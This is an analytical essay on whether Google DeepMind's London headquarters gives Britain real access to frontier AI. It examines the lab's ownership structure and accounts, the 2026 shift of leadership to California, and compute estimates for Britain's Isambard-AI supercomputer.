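# Does a foreign-owned frontier AI lab on home soil give the host state access to frontier AI?

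## What a host country could mean by access to frontier AI

Google DeepMind is one of a few laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. It is headquartered in London and employs around 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. Alphabet, Google's American parent company, owns the lab, which develops Gemini, Google's main family of models. The British government would like to use those models in public services and research, and to have its own specialists examine new ones for dangers before their public release. How much does having the headquarters in London help the government do either, given that the lab's owner is American?

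The lab, its parent company and the parent state are easy to confuse. The lab is the organisation of researchers and engineers, with its offices. The parent company owns the lab and whatever the lab makes. The parent state is the country whose law governs the parent company. For Google DeepMind, the parent state is the United States and the host state is Britain. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) sets out how Britain and the lab would work together. Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, signed it on the lab's behalf in December 2025, but the company party is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

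### How a London lab came to have an American owner

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 (Fortune, 2025). The price was £400 million, according to *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column. In *A Lost Decade?*, a critical history of British industrial policy on AI, Davies found no formal government statement on the sale and only one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, several months after the deal closed. Davies notes that DeepMind cited access to computing power as a reason for selling. In a 2018 essay, the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale and whether it might still buy the company back.

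DeepMind remained a separate entity within Google until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its AI research team in California, to form Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would run the combined lab and that it would have Google's computing resources to support it. Hassabis then directed much of the American company's AI work from London. In August 2026 he became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View earlier that year, took over running the lab, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

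### What there is to have access to

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, the developer passes enormous quantities of text, code and images through it, repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights to improve its predictions. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which in practice means specialised chips in large data centres. Running a model means using the trained weights to answer requests. A single answer needs far less compute than training, but a service with millions of users needs a lot of it.

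Most people who use a frontier model never hold its weights. They send questions over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. If the developer stops answering, they can no longer use the model. Someone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can keep running the model without the developer's cooperation.

### Six kinds of access

A minister who says the country has access to frontier AI could mean any of six things: ordinary public use, priority access, pre-release testing, assured supply, possession of the model weights, or the ability to build a successor model.

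Ordinary public use is available to anyone with an account. Civil servants in Leeds and Ottawa can both subscribe to Gemini. Such use can still be very valuable. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that almost 190,000 British researchers have used AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. But the public gets only what a company chooses to release, which is not always its best model. At the start of October 2026, Google was limiting Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Hürriyet Daily News).

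Priority access is a promise that chosen users will get a tool earlier than others, or on better terms. Google DeepMind made this promise to British scientists in the December 2025 memorandum. It covers the lab's latest scientific tools, including AlphaGenome, which helps to interpret DNA, AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms, the WeatherNext forecasting models, and a research assistant called AI co-scientist. The lab and Google's cloud business made a vaguer commitment to government departments, which was to "explore" a version of Gemini for them.

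In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it. In Britain, this body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 to measure what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in June of that year to open their models to the British government for research and safety purposes, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. Through testing, the state learns about upcoming models and can press the company to fix faults, but hospitals and ministries don't gain a right to use the models.

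Assured supply means use of a model that neither the company nor its government can withdraw at will. If the operator of Britain's electricity grid came to depend on a frontier model, it would need that model to keep working through a dispute between London and Washington, which an ordinary subscription does not guarantee. A binding commitment from both the company and the American government would provide some assurance, and a copy of the model on machines under British control would provide more. Robert Trager of Oxford University described the issue to Parliament in 2026 as whether the country has "reliable, sovereign access to the frontier of artificial intelligence". According to the Oxford briefing summarised in the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026), the country depends on commercial relationships that others can change or end.

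Having the weights would settle part of that. Google publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, but not those of Gemini. Any government can download Gemma and run it for as long as it likes. A state that had Gemini's weights would still need somewhere to run them, and the Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity and has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Its copy would also fall behind as the developer released newer models.

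The most demanding kind of access is the ability to build a successor. That takes experienced researchers, data, a very large amount of compute, and enough money to fund several rounds of training. London has plenty of researchers, though many of them work for foreign companies. In one smaller-scale attempt, Cosine, a company in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme, is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign, with delivery planned for late 2026, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

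These six kinds of access do not form a hierarchy in which each level includes the ones below it. A state that downloads an open model can keep using it permanently but gets no early look at the next one. A state can also have deep testing access without assured supply, as Britain found in June 2026. It had had testing arrangements with the leading labs for three years when the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Those arrangements gave no British company a right to keep using the models, and Downing Street had to lobby the White House for an exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

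This sort of gap is easy to miss when "access" is used loosely. In October 2025, Turobov wrote in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that Britain clearly did not lack access to advanced technology. That was correct for ordinary use, but eight months later a decision in Washington had temporarily ended part of that use, which was the sort of danger Turobov was warning about.

### Two views of what presence is worth

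Being on home soil is a matter of degree. Google DeepMind is the main case of a foreign-owned lab in Britain, but other American labs have staff there too. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, OpenAI had about 200 people in London in April 2026 and had taken an office with room for 544. It wants the city to be its largest research hub outside the United States. Anthropic had more than 200 people there and was planning space for up to 800, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). Google DeepMind's British workforce is perhaps ten times the size of either, and it is the only one of the three that started in London and kept its headquarters there.

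Those who value the presence of such a lab argue that it gives the host state influence and early knowledge of what is being developed. In March 2025 Hassabis argued, in remarks Sandle reported for Reuters, that Britain needs to be at the forefront of the technology, for geopolitical as well as economic reasons, if it wants a say in how the world uses it. A lab's presence might help because ministers and officials know the people who build the models, and researchers move between the lab, the universities and the government's own testing body. The company also has staff and a reputation in the country, which give it some reason to keep the government friendly. Foreign ownership need not prevent any of this and may even have helped. The Bloomberg column regrets the drift of power to California but concedes that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to sustain its research culture for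 so long.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* gives this view a theoretical basis by treating sovereignty as the capacity to act strategically and to choose. It regards complete self-sufficiency as out of reach for most countries. If that is right, a strong partner nearby may be most of what a country like Britain can sensibly hope for.

Sceptics answer that a foreign-owned lab gives its host state no more access than a customer abroad would have. Turobov comes close to this view, arguing that a government that can use AI only on a single supplier's terms has "rented access", and that the people who set those terms can revise them elsewhere. But Turobov also says the DeepMind sale left Britain with "influence but not sovereign control", which concedes a good part of the opposing case. A brief from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) is milder still. It accepts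 that Britain's partnerships with large technology companies provide valuable access to frontier systems, but objects that they were not designed to build up British capability.

The full sceptical claim is therefore stronger than what these critics assert, but there is some evidence for it. In June 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic, both Californian companies, made the same pledge to the British government as Google DeepMind did, so it is hard to see what DeepMind's London headquarters added. However, both Californian companies had recently set up European headquarters in Britain, so they were not wholly absent from the country.

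The dispute also bears on what Britain should do. IPPR's *Locked in*, a think-tank report from November 2026, describes two camps. One would accept dependence on American models and negotiate the best terms available. The other would spread the country's reliance more widely and build technology that others need in turn. It matters a good deal to the first camp whether having the lab in London improves the terms.

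### What evidence would decide between them

One test of whether hosting matters is whether Google DeepMind treats Britain better than labs with headquarters abroad do. Some of this can be measured, such as how long before release AISI receives a model, whether it gets the version the company will sell, how much time and technical help its testers have, and whether British scientists receive a new tool before their colleagues in other countries. If AISI gets as much from Anthropic and OpenAI as from Google DeepMind, hosting is probably not the reason for its access. AISI's own quality would be a more likely reason, since a company may want a good outside test of its model wherever the testers work.

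What the lab's parent does for other governments also matters. In October 2026, Google was voluntarily giving the American government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. If the American government sees each new model at least as early as the British government does, then early access is not a special benefit of having the lab in London.

It is harder to establish whether any advantage survives an objection from the parent state. Something like a test came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). About two weeks later the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's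 testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Neither report names Google among the companies that received the request. Perhaps the White House treated Google differently because its lab has its headquarters in London, which would be evidence that hosting a lab helps a state get access. But the White House may also have asked Google without anyone reporting it, or Google may have had no new model that worried it that week. The official's reason applies equally to Alphabet and the other two companies. If Google DeepMind had given AISI an unreleased model during those weeks, over an American objection, while Anthropic was holding its own back, that would be strong evidence that hosting helps. If Google never received the request, we can't tell from this episode what its London lab would have done.

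## Who owns the models and takes the decisions at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind could give AISI a model over an American objection only if someone with authority over the model agreed, and most of that authority lies in California. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, not a separate company. Its British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, was founded in 2010 and still files annual accounts. That company's only share belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. Google LLC and then Alphabet are further up the ownership chain.

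According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the British company had two directors that year, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Hassabis, who ran the lab, was not on the board. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors say they leave operational decisions to managers. The managers keep Alphabet's board informed about research collaborations and legal compliance, and the directors receive the same information. The British board seems to exist mainly to meet company law requirements.

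### A research contractor with one customer

DeepMind Technologies took in £1,325 million in 2024, down from £1,527 million in 2023. The money came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. The fees include a profit margin, and the company made £174 million after tax. When a British business pays for Gemini, the money goes to another part of Google.

The company's profit is therefore a poor guide to how well the lab's models sell. In 2019 the company had revenue of £265.5 million and administrative expenses of £717 million, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. By 2024 its expenses had risen by about £400 million and its revenue by more than £1 billion. The losses ended mainly because the rest of the group paid it far more for research.

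A company that sells its own models owns the weights, sets the price, chooses its customers and signs contracts with them, so it can make a promise to a foreign government and keep it, as far as its own government allows. DeepMind Technologies instead sells research to its owner and, judging by its accounts, has no model of its own to offer the National Health Service.

DeepMind Technologies does not employ the researchers either. Its directors write that the workforce is "directly employed by other Alphabet group companies" and give no headcount. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no headcount in any of the accounts from 2019 to 2024. The other Alphabet companies pay the staff and charge DeepMind Technologies for the cost. In 2024 these charges came to £1,012 million, about nine-tenths of its administrative expenses. The directors list this reliance on other companies for talent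 among the main risks to the business.

Many of the London staff probably have contracts with Google UK Limited, though the accounts do not name the employer. The company sells research and marketing to the group. Its board consists of a financial controller and a legal director, according to its *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*.

DeepMind Technologies spends a billion pounds a year on staff but owns almost no equipment. At the end of 2024 its physical assets had a book value, meaning their cost less wear and tear, of £176,000, all of it in furniture and fittings. Its computers had cost only £709,000 and had been written down to nothing. Other companies in the group own the machines that train Gemini.

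Hogarth suggested in 2018 that Britain might buy DeepMind back. Based on these figures, if Alphabet sold DeepMind Technologies to the British government now, the government would get some patents and furniture, several hundred million pounds that other Alphabet companies owe DeepMind, and a research agreement that the customer would presumably want to end. The government would have to negotiate separately for the staff, the model weights and the computers.

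OpenAI's British subsidiary works in much the same way. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the subsidiary charges its research to its American parent and had revenue of £293 million in 2025. Unlike DeepMind Technologies, it has its own employees, an average of 110 that year, and it also develops OpenAI's commercial business in Britain. Although DeepMind began as an independent London company and OpenAI's subsidiary as a branch of a Californian one, the two now formally have the same role for their owners.

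### Patents, the name and the weights

The British company does own some intellectual property. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, an entry in a commercial index of patents and trade marks, lists more than 400 records under the company's name. One, published in June 2026, covers a way of splitting up machine-learning models automatically and lists an American company, GDM Holding LLC, as co-owner. Another, published in April 2026, covers the use of one AI model to produce training data for a second and lists the British company as the only owner. Two records are too few to establish whether ownership is moving to the United States.

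Even full ownership of the patents would give Britain little access to the models. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and the application makes the method public. It doesn't include the weights, so a British company could hold every patent on the training of Gemini and still be unable to run it. The lab's name is not wholly British property either, since Google LLC owns its American registration, according to Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark*.

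A parent company can also move intellectual property within its group. On 31 October 2019 DeepMind Technologies transferred some of its intellectual property to another Alphabet company, which City AM connects with Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business. The assets had a book value of zero but could still have had value, because the company records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs and so does not list inventions from its own research as assets. For the same reason, Gemini's absence from the 2024 accounts does not by itself prove that someone else owns it.

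The accounts do not make clear who owns Gemini's weights. However, a contractor normally passes the results of its work to the customer who pays for it, and Google acts as the owner by selling Gemini, withholding the weights and deciding who may use each model. Engineers in London presumably work with the weights of unreleased models every day, so they can run a model within Google's systems, but they have no right to pass it on. An engineer who sent AISI a copy without permission would be giving away their employer's trade secrets.

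### The failed bid for autonomy

DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to loosen Google's control. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had asked for an independent legal structure for their research. One idea was a structure common among non-profits, because the founders thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over.

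The British company register may contain a trace of the plan. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED* records a company of that name, incorporated in August 2019 and since dissolved. It was limited by guarantee, so it had members instead of shareholders, as many charities do. The form and date would fit the reported plan, but the only purpose listed in the entry is research, so the connection is a guess.

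If the talks had succeeded, a body outside Google's management might have had a say over the lab's most powerful systems. This would not have given Britain control, but a British minister would have had someone other than Google to persuade.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain changed very little in law. The directors of DeepMind Technologies write that it had "no impact on the operations of the company". But in practice it brought the lab much closer to Google's products, and by 2026 Hassabis was calling the lab the "AI engine room of Google".

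The merger had mixed results for Britain. It made the lab harder to separate from Google, but it also put someone in London in charge of the parent company's most important technology. Google could undo the second effect by giving that job to someone based elsewhere.

### How leadership moved to California in 2026

In June 2026 staff moved into the lab's new London headquarters, Platform 37. The handover from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu followed two months later.

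Pichai and Hassabis announced the changes to staff on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis, who chairs the lab, also became chief scientist of Alphabet and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, the group's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now oversees Gemini's development, research on future frontier models, and the Gemini app teams. He reports directly to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis wrote that he would keep advising the lab's leaders from the new offices in London.

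Control of Gemini had passed from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu before the job titles changed. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that oversight of the models moved to Mountain View with Kavukcuoglu. Constantin also cites a report by the news site Semafor that Hassabis had been withdrawing from daily management for about a year. Hassabis likewise wrote in his own message that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". If the dates are right, Hassabis was already giving up control of Gemini when he signed the memorandum with the British government in December 2025.

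The move has two published explanations. Google's is that Hassabis chose it. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" and for using AI to cure disease.

The other explanation is that the lab was in trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, blames low morale, departing researchers and late models. According to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), this account draws on three current employees and one former employee. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) separately reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing powerful new models, and that several leading researchers,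 including one of the heads of Gemini, had left for competitors. On the same day, Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to found a company, though Google said that this was unrelated to Hassabis's move. Constantin adds that Hassabis had demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024. If so, he would have had to answer for the later delays.

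Both explanations may be true. Someone who preferred science to management could well have been glad to hand over a late product, and Pichai could have been glad to let him. The employees knew the mood in the lab but perhaps not what the two men said to each other, and a company announcement was unlikely to mention a forced departure. In either version, Google's leaders settled the matter among themselves and the British government had no part in it.

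Within weeks, Google was also moving a team of roughly 90 people who work on responsible AI development out of the lab and into its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The reorganisation was due in early September. Global affairs, which Kent Walker heads, is closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting dangers in new models.

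This could help or harm the host state. People who understand a model's risks will now sit closer to the people who deal with governments, which could make it easier for British officials to reach them. But if the worried employees are right, the team will have less freedom to reach awkward conclusions, and what it tells officials will be less useful.

### What staff could and could not change

Google DeepMind's presence in London can give Britain influence through the staff there only if they have some influence over Google. Their 2026 dispute with the company over military work is a fairly direct test of whether they do.

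In April Google agreed with the Pentagon to let the American military use its technology, Axios reports. Google was one of seven AI companies whose systems the Pentagon planned to put on classified military networks, according to MoneyAM, a British financial news site. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

Others joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU), in what the union called "unprecedented numbers". The unionising staff in Britain wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI. They also wanted it to restore its abandoned promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. MoneyAM reports that the lab's management offered in May to discuss recognising the union.

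The staff secured talks about how the company would deal with them. Neither outlet reports that Google changed the Pentagon agreement in response. Union recognition might not have helped with that, because the bargaining rights it carries under British law cover pay, hours and holidays. Staff would have a say over Google's customers only if Google chose to give them one.

Resignations may put more pressure on the company than petitions, since an AI lab depends on a small number of people whom its competitors would gladly hire. Axios lists the protests, the delayed model and the loss of senior researchers among the pressures on Google before the August change. But employees who resign lose any influence they had inside the company.

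The dispute suggests that Britain should not count on London staff to stop the company from doing something the US government wants. It concerned a large contract with that government, which is probably the hardest kind of decision for a foreign workforce to overturn. Staff may have much more say over other decisions, such as which scientific problems to work on or how thoroughly to test a model.

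### Influence but not sovereign control

Turobov calls what happened to the lab "the DeepMind pattern". A British company does excellent research, but Britain lacks the infrastructure to turn that research into a large business. The company has to find a foreign buyer to reach the market, and Britain keeps some influence, but not control, over a capability it helped create. Turobov expects this to happen again unless Britain builds more of that infrastructure.

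The history of DeepMind supports most of these steps. The founders cited computing power as a reason for selling, and the sale took ownership abroad. Davies's history of British AI policy, published by the AI Now Institute, indicates how much was at stake. British work accounted for 7.2% of citations in a count of the top 100 recent AI papers in 2023, but only 1.9% without DeepMind. The argument is weak where it assumes that a sale was the only way to reach the market, because DeepMind is one case and its founders might have found other investors. British ownership alone also would not have brought control if the company had then rented its computers from an American supplier.

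Turobov argues that a state is a partner rather than a dependent if it can enforce its terms. Turobov wants the state to have powers including the authority to audit AI systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils, with access to their weights and training data. Google DeepMind's presence in London does not make such access easier to get. The British subsidiary has no evident power to grant it for Gemini, so a British hospital would have to ask Google, as a Canadian hospital would.

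However, decisions about AI go beyond contracts and releases. Someone also has to choose which ideas to pursue, notice that a method works, and judge whether a result is dangerous. Many of the people who do this for Google work in London, and staff costs of over a billion pounds in one year strongly suggest that this is not a token office. Some of them also know ministers and officials personally.

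Hassabis is the best example. In July 2026 Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* (2026) ranked him first in the magazine's annual list of influential people in British technology. He is still in London and still works with Pichai on strategy. A British minister can probably get a well-informed answer from him about what Google expects from AI over the next few years, and few governments have someone so senior nearby.

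But Hassabis no longer runs the lab, which limits what Britain can gain from this relationship. He can advise Kavukcuoglu to give AISI more time with a model, or put Britain's case to Pichai, but the decision is theirs. The reply was stronger between 2023 and 2025, when the person British officials knew best was also in charge of Gemini. An executive in California is now responsible even for research priorities, where London's influence is most plausible. However, Kavukcuoglu spent 13 years at DeepMind, so he may give more weight to London colleagues than an outsider would.

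The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. The accounts, the Pentagon agreement and the change of leadership concern who gets a model, who signs for it, who runs the lab and which customers Google accepts. The evidence on all of these favours Turobov. The evidence for the reply concerns research, skills and conversation, and it is thinner, partly because private advice leaves few public records. It would be much stronger with an example of Google delaying a release, or of AISI receiving a model earlier, because a senior person in London had asked for it.

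Know-how is the only asset that can leave Google without its agreement, within the limits of employment contracts and trade-secret law. AISI or a British university can hire a researcher who helped train Gemini and knows a good deal about what works and what fails, but the weights and computers stay with Google.

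## Why computing power limits what local researchers can do alone

If fifty researchers left Google DeepMind's London office and offered to build a successor to Gemini for the British government, they would bring considerable know-how but no computers. The lack of computers would probably stop them, because they could neither reproduce the lab's models nor keep improving them without Google's machines.

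Local researchers could look for another backer, but there are few. The non-profit institute Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google is also adding computing power very quickly. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and gets many of them through the American chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined power of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison. Some of those TPUs serve Google's cloud customers rather than its own lab, but the quarter's shipments had almost 370 times the computing power of Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 chips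 of roughly the H100's speed.

### How long Britain's biggest public machine would need

That supercomputer is Isambard-AI, in Bristol. When it opened it was more powerful than all of Britain's other supercomputers combined, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. A simple formula gives the time it would need to train a model:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

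An operation is one addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. A common assumption for a well-run training job is 40%.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each of Isambard-AI's chips has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the sum is:

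5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.3 years

The number of chips is reliable because it comes from the machine's owner, in the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university also advertises a speed of 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip. But Lockwood points out in *Isambard AI* that this figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers. It also appears to include a shortcut that skips zeros, which is of little use in most training. With the 16-bit numbers that developers have traditionally used, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A team that trained in 8-bit arithmetic might halve the time to a little over three and a half years. At the full advertised speed and 40% utilisation, the job would still take almost two years.

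The number of operations is the least certain input to this calculation. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative and lists the compute behind Gemini 3 Pro as unknown. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores. If the number of operations were off by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be as low as four years or as high as fifteen.

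*Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, from Epoch AI, treats one year as the practical maximum for a training run, and actual runs are still shorter. No one would run a longer job, because chips and methods improve so fast that a team that started later would finish first with a better model. Large developers get round the limit by adding machines, as Google did when it trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters. In one year, the whole of Isambard-AI could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if no other scientists used it.

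That is still enough for some impressive models. The following table applies the same formula to estimates Epoch AI published in May 2026. The last column shows each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 16 weeks | 126 |
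| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 days | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 years | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | just under a year | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 31 days | 148 |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the British supercomputer Isambard-AI about 19 years. Combining it with every other British supercomputer would still leave the job taking more than half that time.

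Public machines have lagged behind the needs of frontier AI for some time. Lehdonvirta (2023), in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, warned that the computing power for large AI models could be out of reach even for medium-sized states, and noted that training ChatGPT would take a single high-end graphics chip about 288 years. With as many such chips as Britain's Isambard-AI has, it would take less than three weeks. Britain could therefore have comfortably trained the ChatGPT of 2022 on this machine, but the leading developers now need many times more computing power than they did then.

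Researchers also need computing power for more than the final training run. Before a company commits months of computing to one model, its staff test many smaller ones to find the best data and settings. Companies spend a lot of their total compute on such experiments, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months, though much of that went on serving customers. The British government's AI investments came to £2 billion in total, according to ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025).

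On Isambard-AI, the fifty researchers could run only a fraction of the experiments they run at Google, which may matter more for them than the seven years. Much of their skill lies in designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their knowledge of what works at the largest scale would start to go out of date.

### What it takes to run a copy

Running a model to produce one answer takes far less computation than training a model. Models produce text in fragments called tokens, and each token takes roughly two operations for every weight the model uses. Large models often use only some of their weights at a time. A 1,000-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took as many operations as about 2.5 trillion such answers.

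A host state with a copy of Gemini's weights could get some use out of it with far less computing power than Google has. It would first need enough memory to hold the weights. Google doesn't publish Gemini's size, but Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte per weight, it would fill 2,800 gigabytes. Each of Isambard-AI's 1,362 units has four chips and about 864 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would fit on four units. In theory, the whole machine could hold 340 copies. The real number would be a good deal lower, because each copy also needs memory for the requests it is processing, and part of each unit's memory is slow.

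Serving a whole country is harder, particularly now that people use models as agents that work on a task for hours. Suppose a long task takes a million tokens and Isambard-AI runs at 10% utilisation, since running a model usually uses less of a chip's maximum speed than training does. It could then complete about 235,000 tasks a day, or fewer than one for every two British civil servants. This is a rough estimate for a hypothetical model, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Even so, Britain could probably run a frontier model for the security services, some hospitals and the electricity grid, but probably could not replace what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to everyone else.

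The hardware would also have to suit the model. Google built Gemini to run on TPUs, while Isambard-AI has Nvidia chips. Either kind can hold the weights, but engineers would have to adapt the software that splits the model across chips and handles thousands of requests at once. A poor adaptation could make the model several times slower. People who have done this work at Google would be very useful, and quite a few of them live in London.

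Someone would then have to maintain the system. The Cambridge brief argues that AI capabilities cannot be "banked", because they improve through use, and that hospital systems in particular need updates, data connections and adjustments that a foreign provider could restrict without warning. A model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data. Engineers could partly make up for this by connecting the model to current documents or by briefly training it further, which Isambard-AI could handle, but they could not turn it into the next version of Gemini.

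### How long a frozen copy would stay useful

Suppose that Google gave Britain a copy of its best public model and then sent nothing more. The copy would keep working as well as it did on the first day. If it could summarise medical letters reliably then, it still would later, and a hospital might need nothing more. But the copy would lose its advantage over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download for free. The time by which those models now lag behind the best ones is a fair estimate of how long that would take.

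Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly worse than the older closed model's. When it required a higher score instead, the lag grew to six months. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the longer gap is probably more accurate for ordinary work.

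If Britain had received a copy of GPT-5 at its release in August 2025, it would have had a model that scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. A little over eight months later, in April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a slightly better open model that scored just under 152 and that Britain could have downloaded for free. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 158.

The gap varies a lot with the task, which is one reason Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing it as a single number. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and about a month later Kimi K3 beat it at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But Kimi K3 lagged at cyberattacks. When AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American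 models. On 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of a program, while the strongest models did so for 20 of them on average.

By October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. A frozen copy of a frontier model would therefore be worth having for about four to ten months in most fields, with cyber defence towards the upper end. A copy of a model that Google had not released might stay useful for longer, because these comparisons include only models with enough public test results. These estimates assume that Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, a British copy of Gemini would stay useful for longer, and Britain would have fewer alternatives to it.

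### Whether data centres in Britain change this

Britain is trying to attract more data centres, and American companies have promised to build or fill many of them. But even a large data centre in Essex would solve only part of the problem. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) assesses countries by where the machines are, which country's company owns the data centre, and which country's company supplies the chips. A country can have many data centres on its soil while foreign companies own them and supply the chips.

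The researchers' census covered nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the providers' 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) had AI chips, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. If the provider must also be a domestic company, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Britain could not have qualified, because none of the nine providers was British. The researchers acknowledge that their census may miss what smaller local firms add. The chips were mostly Nvidia's, and Taiwan made the vast majority of them.

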